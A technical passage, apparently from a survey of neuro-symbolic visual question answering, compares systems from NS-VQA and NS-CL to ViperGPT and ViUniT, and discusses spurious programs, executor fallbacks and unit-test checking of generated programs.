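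Yi and colleagues also show a program from NS-VQA that they call spurious. It finds the object in front of the brown thing, intersects the result with the set of all objects, and returns the colour. But that intersection never changes the result, so the program is redundant and gives the same answer as the reference program on every scene.

On CLEVR-Humans, NS-VQA's advantage over Johnson and colleagues' model shrinks as the number of annotated programs grows. After fine-tuning on people's questions, NS-VQA scores 67.8% with 500 CLEVR programs, against 49.2% for the older model. With 18,000 programs, the scores are 67.0% and 66.6%. Both systems use the same set of operations, and the range of questions those operations can express probably limits accuracy at this point.

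### Why a fixed executor improves the reward

Suppose the generator is choosing between a correct program, which has probability *p*, and a wrong one. Let r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities that the correct and the wrong program lead to the right answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is J = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂. Its gradient with respect to *s*, the log-odds of the correct program, is

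∂J/∂s = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

Learning therefore depends on the gap between r₁ and r₂. With untrained modules, both programs are right about equally often, so the gradient is close to zero. With half-trained modules, r₁ might be 0.7 and r₂ 0.6, which gives a gradient of 0.016 for p = 0.2. With hand-written operations and an accurate table, r₁ is close to 1, while a wrong program might still answer half of all yes/no questions correctly. For r₁ = 0.99 and r₂ = 0.5, the gradient is 0.078, about five times as large.

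Learned modules can also adapt to a wrong program until r₂ exceeds r₁, and training then favours the wrong program. NS-VQA avoids this because its modules are fixed Python functions. Its `relate[left]` compares coordinates, so a generator that consistently swaps left and right gets wrong answers.

Spurious programs can still earn the full reward. A program that fails to run can too, if the random guess is correct. A sound executor doesn't help when the generator writes the wrong program. NS-VQA, which uses hand-written operations, did poorly on CLOSURE's "and" and "or" questions.

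### Where the supervision went

The modules of Johnson and colleagues learned from answers, without any object labels. NS-VQA's scene parser needs 4,000 images in which every object is labelled with its outline, colour, material, shape, size and 3D position. CLEVR doesn't include outlines, so Yi and colleagues rendered these images themselves. If the images average 6.5 objects each, as in Kim and colleagues' CLEVR sample, they contain about 26,000 labelled objects, or almost 100 for each of the 270 annotated programs. Rendering software produces these labels automatically, but people would have to add them to photographs by hand.

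The 40 functions are supervision too, since they define "left", "same size" and "fewer" for the system. The designer also decides what the table records, and the system can't answer questions about anything missing from it. Each image's table takes up less than 100 bytes, compared with at least 20,000 for the image features that a module network uses.

Yi and colleagues took one, two or three annotated programs from each of CLEVR's 90 question templates rather than sampling at random. If all templates were equally common, a random sample of 270 programs would miss about four templates, and a random sample of 90 would miss about 33. Questions that people wrote cannot be sampled this way because they do not come with a list of templates.

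### A correct program on a wrong table

CLEVR-CoGenT swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and testing. With a generator trained from 500 annotated programs, NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% on the familiar combinations to 63.9% on the new ones, lower than the 73.7% of Johnson and colleagues' learned modules.

Yi and colleagues traced the problem to the scene parser, which had learned to recognise shapes partly by colour. The detector's design may have contributed, because it treats each combination of shape, material and colour, such as "blue rubber cube", as one of 48 classes, and 16 of these never occur in the restricted training images. When they substituted a scene parser trained on ordinary CLEVR images, accuracy on the new combinations was 99.7%, so the generator and the executor did not cause the problem.

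The programs were correct, so reading them alone would not have revealed the mistake. It was visible in the table, where, for example, a red cube appeared as a red cylinder.

| Scene parser | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on familiar combinations | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 images of new combinations | 64.9 | 98.9 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of image | 99.6 | 99.0 |
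| Separate greyscale network for shape | 99.6 | 98.4 |

The greyscale network restores the accuracy without any images of the new combinations, because it can't use colour to recognise shape. This works only because the researchers knew which cue was misleading. Fine-tuning on the new combinations alone just reverses the bias.

### Learning the table's labels from answers

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for most of these labels. Its system, NS-CL, also runs fixed operations on a list of detected objects, but it learns from questions and answers what "red" or "cube" looks like.

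NS-CL describes each object *o* by a vector of image features. A small network for each attribute converts this into a new vector, and each concept has a learned vector of its own. The probability that an object is a cube depends on how similar the two are:

p(*o* is a cube) = σ((⟨shape(*o*), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is cosine similarity, σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, and γ and τ are constants. A soft mask represents a set of objects, with one probability per object. `filter` and `and` take the smaller of two probabilities for each object, `exist` takes the largest probability in the mask, and `count` adds the probabilities up.

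Take the cylinder question on the invented scene, and suppose NS-CL has already identified the cube with certainty.

| | Red cylinder | Green sphere | Blue cube | Grey cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the cube | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cylinder | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both (smaller value) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

`exist` returns 0.7, the probability of "yes". This value came from the probability that the red cylinder is a cylinder, and since "yes" is correct, backpropagation increases both. If the red cylinder were absent, `exist` would return 0.2 and the correct answer would be "no", so training would lower the probability that the green sphere is a cylinder. The system therefore learns about individual objects from one-word answers, provided that the program is right.

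At the start, neither the program nor the concepts are right, so Mao and colleagues use a curriculum. The first lesson has short questions about single objects in scenes with three objects. The second adds spatial relations, and the third uses all of CLEVR's questions, while the scenes grow to ten objects. Without the gradual increase in the number of objects, the concepts did no better than random guessing, even on the simplest questions. Training didn't converge without the gradual increase in program length.

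In CLEVR, a `filter` follows every `relate`, which made concepts such as "left" harder to learn. For the second lesson, Mao and colleagues therefore added questions about how many objects are on one side of a given object, so that the answer depends directly on the relation.

### Searching for programs that give the right answer

In the third lesson, Mao and colleagues stop sampling programs. For each question they list the possible programs, run them all with the concepts learned so far, and keep those that return the right answer. Some of these are spurious. Raising the log-probability of every kept program equally would reward the spurious programs as much as the correct one, so they weight each program by its current probability. Because p ∇log p = ∇p, this is the same as raising the total probability of the kept programs.

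Suppose a correct program has probability 0.6, a spurious program that also returns the right answer has probability 0.2, and programs that return wrong answers share the remaining 0.2. With equal weights, the gradient is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 for the correct program's score and 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the spurious one's, so training pushes their probabilities towards equality. With the weighting, the gradients are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the correct program's lead grows. If the spurious program had started ahead, the weighting would have favoured it, and only other scenes, on which it fails, could reverse this.

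After training on 5,000 images, NS-CL answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 54.2% for the module network of Mascharka and colleagues trained on a similar amount of data. More than 99.9% of NS-CL's programs gave the right answer when Mao and colleagues ran them on the true list of objects. This test accepts programs equivalent to the correct one, but also spurious programs that happen to give the right answer for that scene.

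NS-CL's training never pairs a question with its program, and Mao and colleagues describe the method as using no program annotations. However, training still uses information about the true programs in other ways. The curriculum sorts questions by program depth. Berlot-Attwell learned from the researchers that the search considered only program templates extracted from the true programs, because a full search was intractable. Hand-written rules also pick out the concept words in each question and mark them as properties, relations or attributes.

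NS-CL needs no colour or shape labels, but its object detector learned from 4,000 rendered images with a box around every object. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) still describes it as needing no annotations on images. NS-CL does need much less annotation than NS-VQA, and using fewer labels can even improve accuracy. On Minecraft scenes, where objects often hide one another, NS-CL scored 93.3% and NS-VQA 87.7%. Mao and colleagues suggest that badly placed boxes gave NS-VQA's scene parser wrong labels during training.

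Learning concepts from answers doesn't protect them from misleading data. When Mao and colleagues trained all of NS-CL on CoGenT's familiar combinations, it also confused shape with colour. They report 98.9% accuracy on the new combinations, but only for a version whose attribute networks were already trained and frozen. Because NS-CL learns its concepts from answers, it is also vulnerable to the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues describe.

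### Counting every way to reach an answer

NS-CL's rules for combining probabilities are approximate. In the cylinder example, the system gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 based on the red cylinder alone, although other objects might also satisfy the question. *Scallop* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the output of the vision networks as a database of uncertain facts and the executor as a set of logical rules in Datalog, a database query language. The cylinder question needs only one rule, which gives the answer "yes" if some X is a cylinder, some Y is a cube, and X is left of Y.

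A proof is a set of facts from which the answer follows. With the cube again certain, the red cylinder provides a proof with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, the green sphere one with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the grey cylinder one with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the facts are independent, the probability that at least one proof holds is

1 − (1 − 0.63)(1 − 0.16)(1 − 0.09) = 0.717

The number of proofs can grow exponentially with the number of facts, so Scallop keeps only the *k* most probable proofs at each step. With *k* = 1 the example gives 0.63, and with *k* = 2 it gives 0.689. The error is at most the summed probability of the discarded proofs. For one question about a photograph, keeping three proofs at each step reduced the total from 2,619 proofs to 39 and the running time from 14 minutes to half a second.

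Gradients pass through the kept proofs to the vision networks, so *k* also affects learning. When Huang and colleagues trained a digit recogniser only on the sums of four handwritten digits, accuracy was 47% with k = 1 and 95% with k = 3.

Scallop was also tested on photographs from GQA, where the task was to find the objects described by a question. The questions required outside knowledge, such as that a giraffe is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Trained on 50,000 examples, Scallop found 84.2% of the objects among its top five guesses, compared with 71.8% for a module network and 62.6% for LXMERT. But Scallop and the module network received each question as a ready-made program, while LXMERT received it in English. The result is therefore evidence about perception and program execution, but not about translating questions into programs.

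### From rendered scenes to photographs

A CLEVR object has one of eight colours and one of three shapes, but photographs have no such fixed list, and the early systems performed poorly on them. When Mao and colleagues tested NS-CL on photographs, using programs from a grammatical parser, it did about as well as a simple network without programs. It answered one question about a cake correctly after locating a dish instead.

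Large pretrained vision models now do much of the scene parser's work. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch, 2026) describes a system for GQA that uses two such models, CLIP and OWL-ViT, without further training, and extracts only the facts needed to answer the question. Its executor has 60 logical rules, which always give the correct answer when the facts and the program are correct. The operations are still fixed while a question is being answered, but people no longer have to write them all. Eiter and colleagues removed some of the rules and had language models restore them from a few example questions, using feedback from the logic solver to correct mistakes.

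Other recent systems divide the work in the same way. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the concepts in an image and a fixed logical circuit applies the rule. This matches or outperforms models that do both. *VIRO* (2026) uses pretrained detectors to find the object that a phrase describes. Its operations include checks on the detectors' output, and if nothing passes, the program stops and reports that there is no such object, where NS-VQA would have returned a guess.

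The scene description remains a source of error. *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) describes a system that reasons over a graph of objects and relations. In the constructed graphs, 94.5% of the objects and 92.9% of the relations were correct. If errors were independent, the three objects and two relations needed to answer a question would all be correct only 73% of the time.

The executor in Kim and colleagues' system, WINE, takes account of this uncertainty. It keeps several possible values for an attribute and returns an answer only if all of them lead to it. On CLEVR, 0.5% of the answers it returned were wrong, compared with 2.4% for NS-VQA's executor with the same perception, though it answered slightly fewer questions. When the possible values lead to different answers, the version for photographs passes the question to Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary vision-language model.

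Kim and colleagues tested this version on 26,018 GQA questions about colours and materials, and always supplied the objects' names and positions. The accuracies here are calculated from the error counts they report.

| System | Relations | Programs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | – | – | 76.5 |
| WINE with Qwen3-VL-8B | from annotations | from annotations | 78.9 |
| WINE with Qwen3-VL-8B | predicted | from annotations | 76.1 |
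| WINE with Qwen3-VL-8B | predicted | predicted | 69.7 |

Symbolic execution improves on the vision-language model only when people supply both the relations and the programs. Replacing the relations with predicted ones removes the gain. Using predicted programs as well lowers the score by a further six points, because a wrong program can produce the same wrong answer for every possible value. The predicted programs in this test came from a small, two-billion-parameter model.

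## Programs written by language models without training annotations

For CLEVR, NS-VQA needed 270 annotated programs and Prob-NMN needed 1,000, and their generators could use only CLEVR's operations. Large language models removed the need to train a generator for each set of operations. They had already learned to write code from text on the internet, so they could write usable programs from a list of available functions and a few examples.

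### Examples in a prompt

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with questions paired with programs, followed by a new question. GPT-3 continued the pattern by writing a program for the new question, with no change to its weights and no access to the image.

Their system, VisProg, has 20 operations, many of which call an existing vision model. `Loc` finds objects with a detector, and `Vqa` uses a small VQA network called ViLT to answer a question about an image or part of one. To determine whether a truck is left or right of people in helmets, VisProg locates the people, crops the image to the area on one side of them and checks it for a truck. An interpreter runs the program one line at a time and stores each output under a name that later lines can use. It also combines pictures of each step's inputs and outputs into what Gupta and Kembhavi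 call a visual rationale.

Gupta and Kembhavi still wrote programs for 31 GQA questions, but they used these annotations in the prompts and did not need to train a network on them.

The rationales helped locate faults. In about 100 GQA examples that Gupta and Kembhavi checked by hand, wrong programs were the most common source of error, affecting 16% of the examples. On a task that involves naming the people and objects in an image, rewording the instructions after looking at the rationales raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 75.7. The reworded instructions were the same ones that had failed, so the gain doesn't predict how well the system would handle new instructions.

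### One ViperGPT program, line by line

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, an OpenAI language model for writing code, to generate ordinary Python programs. The prompt describes each available function's purpose, inputs and outputs, much like documentation for a programmer. The prompt also contains 10 to 16 hand-written example programs per dataset, according to *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen, 2024).

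In one example, a photograph shows two children and eight muffins, and the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair.

| Line of the program | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `def execute_command(image):` | starts a function that takes the photograph as input | – |
| `image_patch = ImagePatch(image)` | makes the vision functions available for this photograph | the whole image |
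| `muffin_patches = image_patch.find("muffin")` | runs an object detector, GLIP, and cuts out each muffin | 8 patches |
| `kid_patches = image_patch.find("kid")` | does the same for the children | 2 patches |
| `return str(len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches))` | counts both lists, divides, rounds down and converts the result to text | "4" |

None of the functions defines "fair". Codex interpreted it as an equal split, as the last line shows. The division is exact for any two counts, but the counts depend on the detector. If GLIP misses one child, the program returns "8", and a reader can find the mistake in the list of patches. If it misses both, Python stops with an error because it can't divide by zero.

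### What changed in the probabilistic model

Prob-NMN's inference network, q(z | x), learned from annotated programs, from the wording of other questions and from answers. In VisProg and ViperGPT, the distribution over programs is instead

p(z | x) = p_LM(z | prompt, x)

where p_LM is a pretrained language model with fixed weights. A wrong answer therefore doesn't make the same program less likely next time. There is no separate program prior or reconstruction network, and no ELBO to maximise. Whatever the system knows about which programs are plausible comes from the language model's pretraining and the prompt.

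Known answers can still be used to choose the examples in a prompt. Stanic and colleagues had a language model write programs for 16 questions with known answers, then used the most successful programs as examples for later questions. People then don't have to write example programs, but each question comes with only one image, so a program that gets the right answer for the wrong reasons can easily be selected.

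These systems usually run a single program instead of summing over many. One version of VisProg, however, runs five times with different examples in the prompt and takes the most common answer. It scored 50.5% on a sample of GQA questions, while a single run with the best of the five prompts scored 48.2%. Vedantam and colleagues gained only half a point by averaging over 20 programs from one inference network. Changing the examples probably produces more varied programs than sampling repeatedly from the same distribution.

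Python now executes the programs, calling frozen vision models that can't learn to perform one another's tasks. Surís and colleagues conclude that their approach guarantees faithfulness, which is true of the Python operations, since `len` always counts and `//` always divides. But nothing guarantees that `find("kid")` returns the children, and some other functions can do far more than one small step.

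### Handing over the whole question

ViperGPT's `simple_query` function sends any question in English to BLIP-2, a vision-language model, so `simple_query(x)` is a valid program for every question *x*. This program satisfies the condition p(a | i, x, z) = p(a | i, z) because *z* contains *x*, but it doesn't show how BLIP-2 reached the answer. The condition was more informative for CLEVR, whose programs consist of 40 fixed symbols and can't contain the question's text.

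ViperGPT's prompt sometimes encourages programs that pass the full question to a vision-language model. It recommends `simple_query` for questions about relations, such as "What is in front of the horse?" For questions that need outside knowledge, an example program gets one guess by working in steps and another by giving BLIP-2 the full question, then calls another function to turn the two guesses into an answer.

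Another example program uses BLIP-2 only when the detector finds nothing. In the same style, a program for the cylinder question might look like this:

```
def execute_command(image):
    scene = ImagePatch(image)
    cubes = scene.find("cube")
    if not cubes:
        return scene.simple_query("Is there a cylinder left of a cube?")
    for cylinder in scene.find("cylinder"):
        if cylinder.horizontal_center < cubes[0].horizontal_center:
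            return "yes"
    return "no"
```

On the invented scene, the program finds the blue cube, compares its position with the red cylinder's and returns "yes". If the detector misses the cube, the system uses BLIP-2 instead, which may well return "yes" too. A log of the run would show which route the system took, but the program and the answer don't. Surís and colleagues removed comments and error handling from the programs printed in the ViperGPT paper, so readers can't see all such branches.

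Stanic and colleagues also found that the code that runs the programs has fallbacks, which give an answer that doesn't depend on the program. If a program fails on a GQA question, BLIP-2 answers the question instead. On RefCOCO, where the task is to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, the system returns an average box if it can't produce a box of its own.

Such fallbacks could account for a large part of ViperGPT's advantage. On GQA, ViperGPT scored 3.4 points higher than BLIP-2 alone. If 10% of the programs failed and BLIP-2 answered those questions at its usual 44.7% accuracy, the fallback would add about 4.5 points. Surís and colleagues do not report the actual failure rate.

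*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) examined how much ViperGPT depends on BLIP-2. BLIP-2 alone often achieved most of ViperGPT's performance or exceeded it, yet ViperGPT kept about 84 to 87% of its performance without BLIP-2. Both results are possible if BLIP-2 and the other functions can answer many of the same questions, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence about which of them produced it. The paper attributes ViperGPT's reported gains over BLIP-2 to the different functions chosen for each task. It also found that breaking a question into simpler English questions worked about as well as writing Python.

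### Replacing what a function returns

Surís and colleagues propose an intervention test to measure how much programs rely on a function. They replace the function's output with an uninformative default, such as the whole image for `find`, then rerun the programs that use it and measure the drop in performance. On RefCOCO, disabling vision functions and disabling Python operations had effects of similar size.

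In the cylinder program, this default would make both the "cube" and the "cylinder" patches the whole image. Their centres would coincide, so the program would always return "no". That answer is wrong for the full scene but right once the red cylinder is gone, so the test needs many images.

The choice of default also affects the result. If `find` returned an empty list instead, BLIP-2 would answer the question and accuracy might hardly change, even though the program normally depends on `find`. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a function is useless.

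A large drop in accuracy in this test shows only that the programs need the function, since disabling a perfect detector would also cause one. Surís and colleagues nonetheless present the test as a way to identify the functions responsible for errors. Replacing a function's output with the correct output is better for that purpose, because the rise in accuracy measures the effect of the function's mistakes, but it requires correct outputs or a more reliable model. Yi and colleagues did something similar when they gave NS-VQA a better scene parser.

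### Programs that fail to run

Stanic and colleagues could not reproduce ViperGPT's RefCOCO score of 72.0. OpenAI had discontinued Codex, so they ran the published code with GPT-3.5 and got 60.5. Without the hand-written examples, the score dropped to 46.7. Some of these examples contain conventions specific to the dataset, such as returning the whole person when a phrase describes clothing.

They then built their own version with other models and sorted its failures on RefCOCO by cause. Some programs stopped because the detector found nothing, some returned the wrong type of output (text instead of a box, for instance), and others failed for reasons such as calling a function that doesn't exist. With ViperGPT's functions, 12.8% of the programs failed to run. Choosing examples automatically and making the detector more sensitive after a failure reduced this to 4.8%. They also added functions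 for common spatial operations, such as finding the object to the left of another. With these functions, the failure rate fell from 9.1% to 3.8%.

These figures don't include programs that run but do the wrong thing. For "the second person from the right", one program sorted the people correctly from left to right and then took the second person from the left. Python reports no error, but someone reading the program can find the mistake.

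### Correct programs on changed images

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* tests whether systems can still apply a rule when the images change but the rule doesn't. It uses three tasks and states the rule in the prompt:

- **Addition:** add two handwritten numbers.
- **XOR:** decide whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones has an odd number of ones.
- **Matching:** check whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

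The images come in three sizes, with three, five or seven objects, digits in a row or digits per number, depending on the task. All systems in the main comparison use the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one, Qwen answers directly, and in another it does so after fine-tuning on the smallest images. Prism passes Qwen's description of the image to a language model, which works out the answer. In ViperGPT, GPT-4o writes one program per task, and that program runs on every image for the task. VLC, the paper's own system, passes Qwen's list of digits or objects to a fixed logical circuit. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest images.

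| System | Addition, 3 | Addition, 7 | XOR, 3 | XOR, 7 | Matching, 3 | Matching, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.0 | 1.9 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 1.4 | 99.8 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 | 30.7 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 42.7 | 96.6 | 84.7 |
| VLC | 54.6 | 52.1 | 97.4 | 60.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |

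The fine-tuned model is very accurate on the smallest images, but its accuracy collapses on larger ones, so it evidently doesn't learn the rule. ViperGPT does well on matching but fails at addition, although GPT-4o's programs are correct for all three tasks. ViperGPT's detector could not pick out the individual digits in the addition images, so Python was given the wrong numbers to add. As with NS-VQA on new colour combinations, a reader could find the problem by looking at the detected boxes but not by reading the program.

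A Python version of the same rule performed almost identically to VLC's circuit, so VLC's advantage doesn't come from using a circuit. VLC receives the rules in logical form and examples of how to list the objects, and it needs no detector. Its steps can be wrong even when its answer is right. On the matching task with seven objects, it listed every shape and colour correctly in 62.4% of the images but answered correctly in 92.2%, so in at least 29.8% of the images it reached the right answer from a wrong list.

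The paper also tests ViperGPT with programs written by a weaker model, CodeLlama-13B. CodeLlama wrote logically incorrect programs for addition and matching, and accuracy on addition fell to almost zero. Each task uses a single program for all its images, so one mistake can affect the answer for every image. Three programs are too few to estimate how often CodeLlama makes mistakes.

ViperGPT's accuracy on matching also fell from 96.6% to about 50% when the objects had unfamiliar colours or shapes. The prompt named the three original colours and shapes, so the program may have allowed only those. But accuracy also fell to 50.4% on the original three-object images when Qwen was replaced with another vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B. A visual program's results therefore depend heavily on the models that its functions call.

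### Training the vision models through a program

The vision models in a visual program can also learn from final answers if the gradient can pass through the program. VisProg blocks the gradient because each step stores only the most probable output. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the probabilities. They turn the program into a graph that records which outputs depend on which inputs and model weights, then compute the probability of the final answer.

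Suppose a program locates an object and asks a question about it. If the detector proposes several boxes, the probability of an answer *s* to that question is

p(s) = Σ_k p(box k) p(s | box k)

If two boxes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the VQA model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, then "yes" has an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

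Logical operations combine the steps. For two conditions with probabilities *p* and *r*, "and" gives *pr*, "or" gives 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), "exclusive or" gives *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*), and "not" turns *p* into 1 − *p*. One NLVR2 statement describes a laptop standing like a tent, with an image on its outward-facing screen. The program checks each photograph for both conditions.

| Step | Before training | After training |
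|---|---|---|
| Tent-like laptop in the left photograph | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Tent-like laptop in the right photograph | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Either of these | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Outward-facing image in the left photograph | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Outward-facing image in the right photograph | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Either of these | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Both conditions | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The statement is true, so training corrected the answer. Wan and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps and call the calculation exact, which it is only when the steps are independent. In an example from their prompt, the program uses the same box around a person with a guitar to answer two questions. If the box is wrong, both answers are likely to be wrong.

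Training adjusts the detector and the VQA model to make the correct final answer more probable. DeepSeek-V3, the language model that writes the programs, stays fixed, so the program is treated as given and the outputs of its steps are the latent variables. With BLIP as the VQA model, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2.

### Do the steps keep their meaning?

Training on final answers could bring back the reasoning shortcuts that frozen models avoid. If the laptop statement were a training example, its "true" label would raise all four "yes" probabilities, even for a photograph without such a laptop. The program is also slightly wrong, because it would accept a tent-like laptop in one photograph and an outward-facing image in the other. Training may also teach the VQA model to compensate for such errors in programs.

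Some features of the method counteract this. Training begins with programs that call a vision model only once, so the final answer is often the correct output for that call. The VQA model also already interprets English questions well before training, which changes only part of the model.

Wan and colleagues show examples in which training corrected a faulty step. In one, the estimated probability that a laptop was made of plastic, which it was, rose from 0.30 to 0.99. They also checked 100 examples from each dataset and found fewer errors by the vision models after training, including a drop of 7 percentage points on NLVR2. But they classified the causes of wrong answers only, so this check would miss faulty steps in programs that still gave the correct answer. They do not report how often each step was correct before and after training.

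Indirect evidence is mixed on whether each step learns its intended function. After training on GQA, the system improved by 4.1 points on questions about another set of photographs, compared with 1.7 points for the same vision-language model trained to answer directly. This suggests that the steps learned something reusable. However, when Wan and colleagues corrupted half of the training programs, the gain on GQA fell only from 3.7 to 2.6 points. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that much of the improvement doesn't depend on each step learning its intended function.

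### Programs against direct answers in 2026

VisProg and ViperGPT initially scored higher on GQA than the vision-language models they called. Later comparisons favour direct answers. In each row of the table below, the same vision-language model answers GQA questions directly and as part of a program-based system. The rows use different sets of questions, so scores are comparable only within a row.

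| System and year | Vision-language model | Direct answers (%) | With programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg, 2022 | ViLT | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| ViperGPT, 2023 | BLIP-2 | 44.7 | 48.1 |
| Stanic and colleagues' version of ViperGPT, 2024 | PaLI-3 | 40.1 | 33.4 |
| VisProg, 2025 test | InternVL1.5-2B | 63.2 | 56.3 |
| WINE, 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.5 | 69.7 |

In the 2025 test by Wan and colleagues, direct answers still scored higher than programs after training, at 64.6% versus 58.0%. Kim and colleagues' WINE might do better with a stronger model to write its programs, but vision-language models now answer many questions that once seemed to require a program.

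Programs remain useful when the task has an exact rule, as in the matching task, or when the model can't take the input as given. VisProg, for example, can check a statement about two photographs using a VQA model that accepts only one at a time. Programs can also help locate objects. On RefCOCO, Stanic and colleagues' system scored 51.2, while its detector alone scored 33.5 when given the whole phrase.

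Code also has another role in current systems. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, distinguish programs whose output is the answer from programs that only prepare the image, for example by cropping it, before a model answers. In the second case, the answer depends on the question as well as the program's output:

p(a | i, x, z) = p(a | run(z, i), x)

By design, the question reaches the model without passing through the program. A person can learn from the code which part of the image the model received, but not how the model used it. GPT-3 wrote VisProg's programs from the question alone, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' formulation the model that writes the code also receives the image. Their distribution over programs is therefore p(z | x, i), and the model's reading of the image, correct or not, can influence the program before any step runs.

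## Checking and training visual programs by running them

When a visual program returns a wrong answer, the fault is slightly more often in the program than in the vision models it calls. In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined 100 predictions from each of three datasets and attributed 58% of all errors to the program's logic, with individual datasets ranging from 49% to 62%. They counted these errors separately from mistakes by the vision models and from reasonable answers that didn't match the dataset's.

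This count starts from wrong answers, so it misses spurious programs. Finding those requires reading programs that gave the right answer. Wu and colleagues read 100 of these for each of four datasets. *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports two such gradings of 100 programs.

| Graders | Programs with right answers, from | Not correct |
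|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | TallyQA (counting) | 13% |
| Wu and colleagues | GQA | 16% |
| Wu and colleagues | RefCOCO (locating an object) | 19% |
| Wu and colleagues | NLVR2 (true or false) | 40% |
| Panagopoulou and colleagues, first grading | GQA | 33% |
| Panagopoulou and colleagues, second grading | GQA | 23% |

The paper is inconsistent about the 33%. According to its abstract, 33% of the programs behind right answers are incorrect, but according to its introduction, only 33% are correct. The introduction adds that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, would need significant rewriting. The abstract's version must be correct, because 70% of 33 is 23, while 70% of 67 would be 47. The abstract of the published version, *ViUniT* (2025), repeats the figure.

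In the second grading, two programmers scored each program from 0 (correct) to 3 (irrelevant). The supplement to *ViUniT* (2025) counts an average score of 1 or lower as "fully correct", although a score of 1 means the program has some issues. The programmers agreed only weakly on the exact scores (a kappa of 0.24). The estimates for GQA therefore probably differ at least partly because people drew the line between correct and incorrect in different places.

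NLVR2 has the most spurious programs because its statements are either true or false, so a program with faulty logic still has an even chance of giving the right answer. Of the 44,500 programs that Wu and colleagues generated for NLVR2, 56% gave the right answer. If 40% of those were spurious, only about a third of all the programs reached the right answer through correct logic.

### Checking the form of the answer

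The simplest automatic check tests only the program's output. An assertion is a line of Python that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write assertions from the question alone, before any program exists. For "What kind of cuisine is this?", the model wrote assertions requiring that the answer be text, that it be one or two words long, and that a language model agree it names a type of cuisine.

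The language model then writes the program with these assertions in its prompt. The assertions check the program's result when it runs. If one fails or the program crashes, BLIP-2 answers instead.

With Llama3-8B writing the programs, this raised accuracy on GQA from 40.1% to 46.1%, while BLIP-2 alone scored 42.4%. Without BLIP-2 as a fallback, accuracy still rose from 39.1% to 43.8%. Most of the gain came from putting the assertions in the prompt, which helps the language model write a better program. Accuracy was already 45.8% when Koo and colleagues put the assertions in the prompt but didn't run them. On about 12,600 questions, the assertions rejected 1,001 results, and using BLIP-2's answers instead added only about 40 right answers.

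Assertions of this kind can't detect most spurious programs. For "Is there a cylinder left of a cube?", they can only check that the answer is "yes" or "no", and a program that swaps left and right always passes that check.

### Testing the program on generated images

Panagopoulou and colleagues test the program's logic by running it on new images for which the right answer is known. Programmers call such a test, a fixed input with an expected output, a unit test. The method, ViUniT, has four steps:

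1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible images, each with the answer that the question should have for that image.
2. The system chooses five descriptions. It first covers every different answer, then adds descriptions that differ as much as possible from those it already has.
3. An image generator turns the descriptions into pictures.
4. Each candidate program runs on all five pictures, and the system uses the program that passes the most tests.

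For the cylinder question, one description might be "a blue cube to the left of a red cylinder", with the expected answer "no". A program that swaps left and right returns "yes" and fails.

The supplement to ViUniT gives an example for the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" The expected answer for each test is in brackets.

| Program | Test 1 (no) | Test 2 (yes) | Test 3 (no) | Test 4 (yes) | Test 5 (yes) | Passed |
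|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: find "plastic table"; "yes" if there is one | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| B: find "plastic" and find "table"; "yes" if there is either | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| C: find "table"; "yes" if a table is plastic | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 5 |

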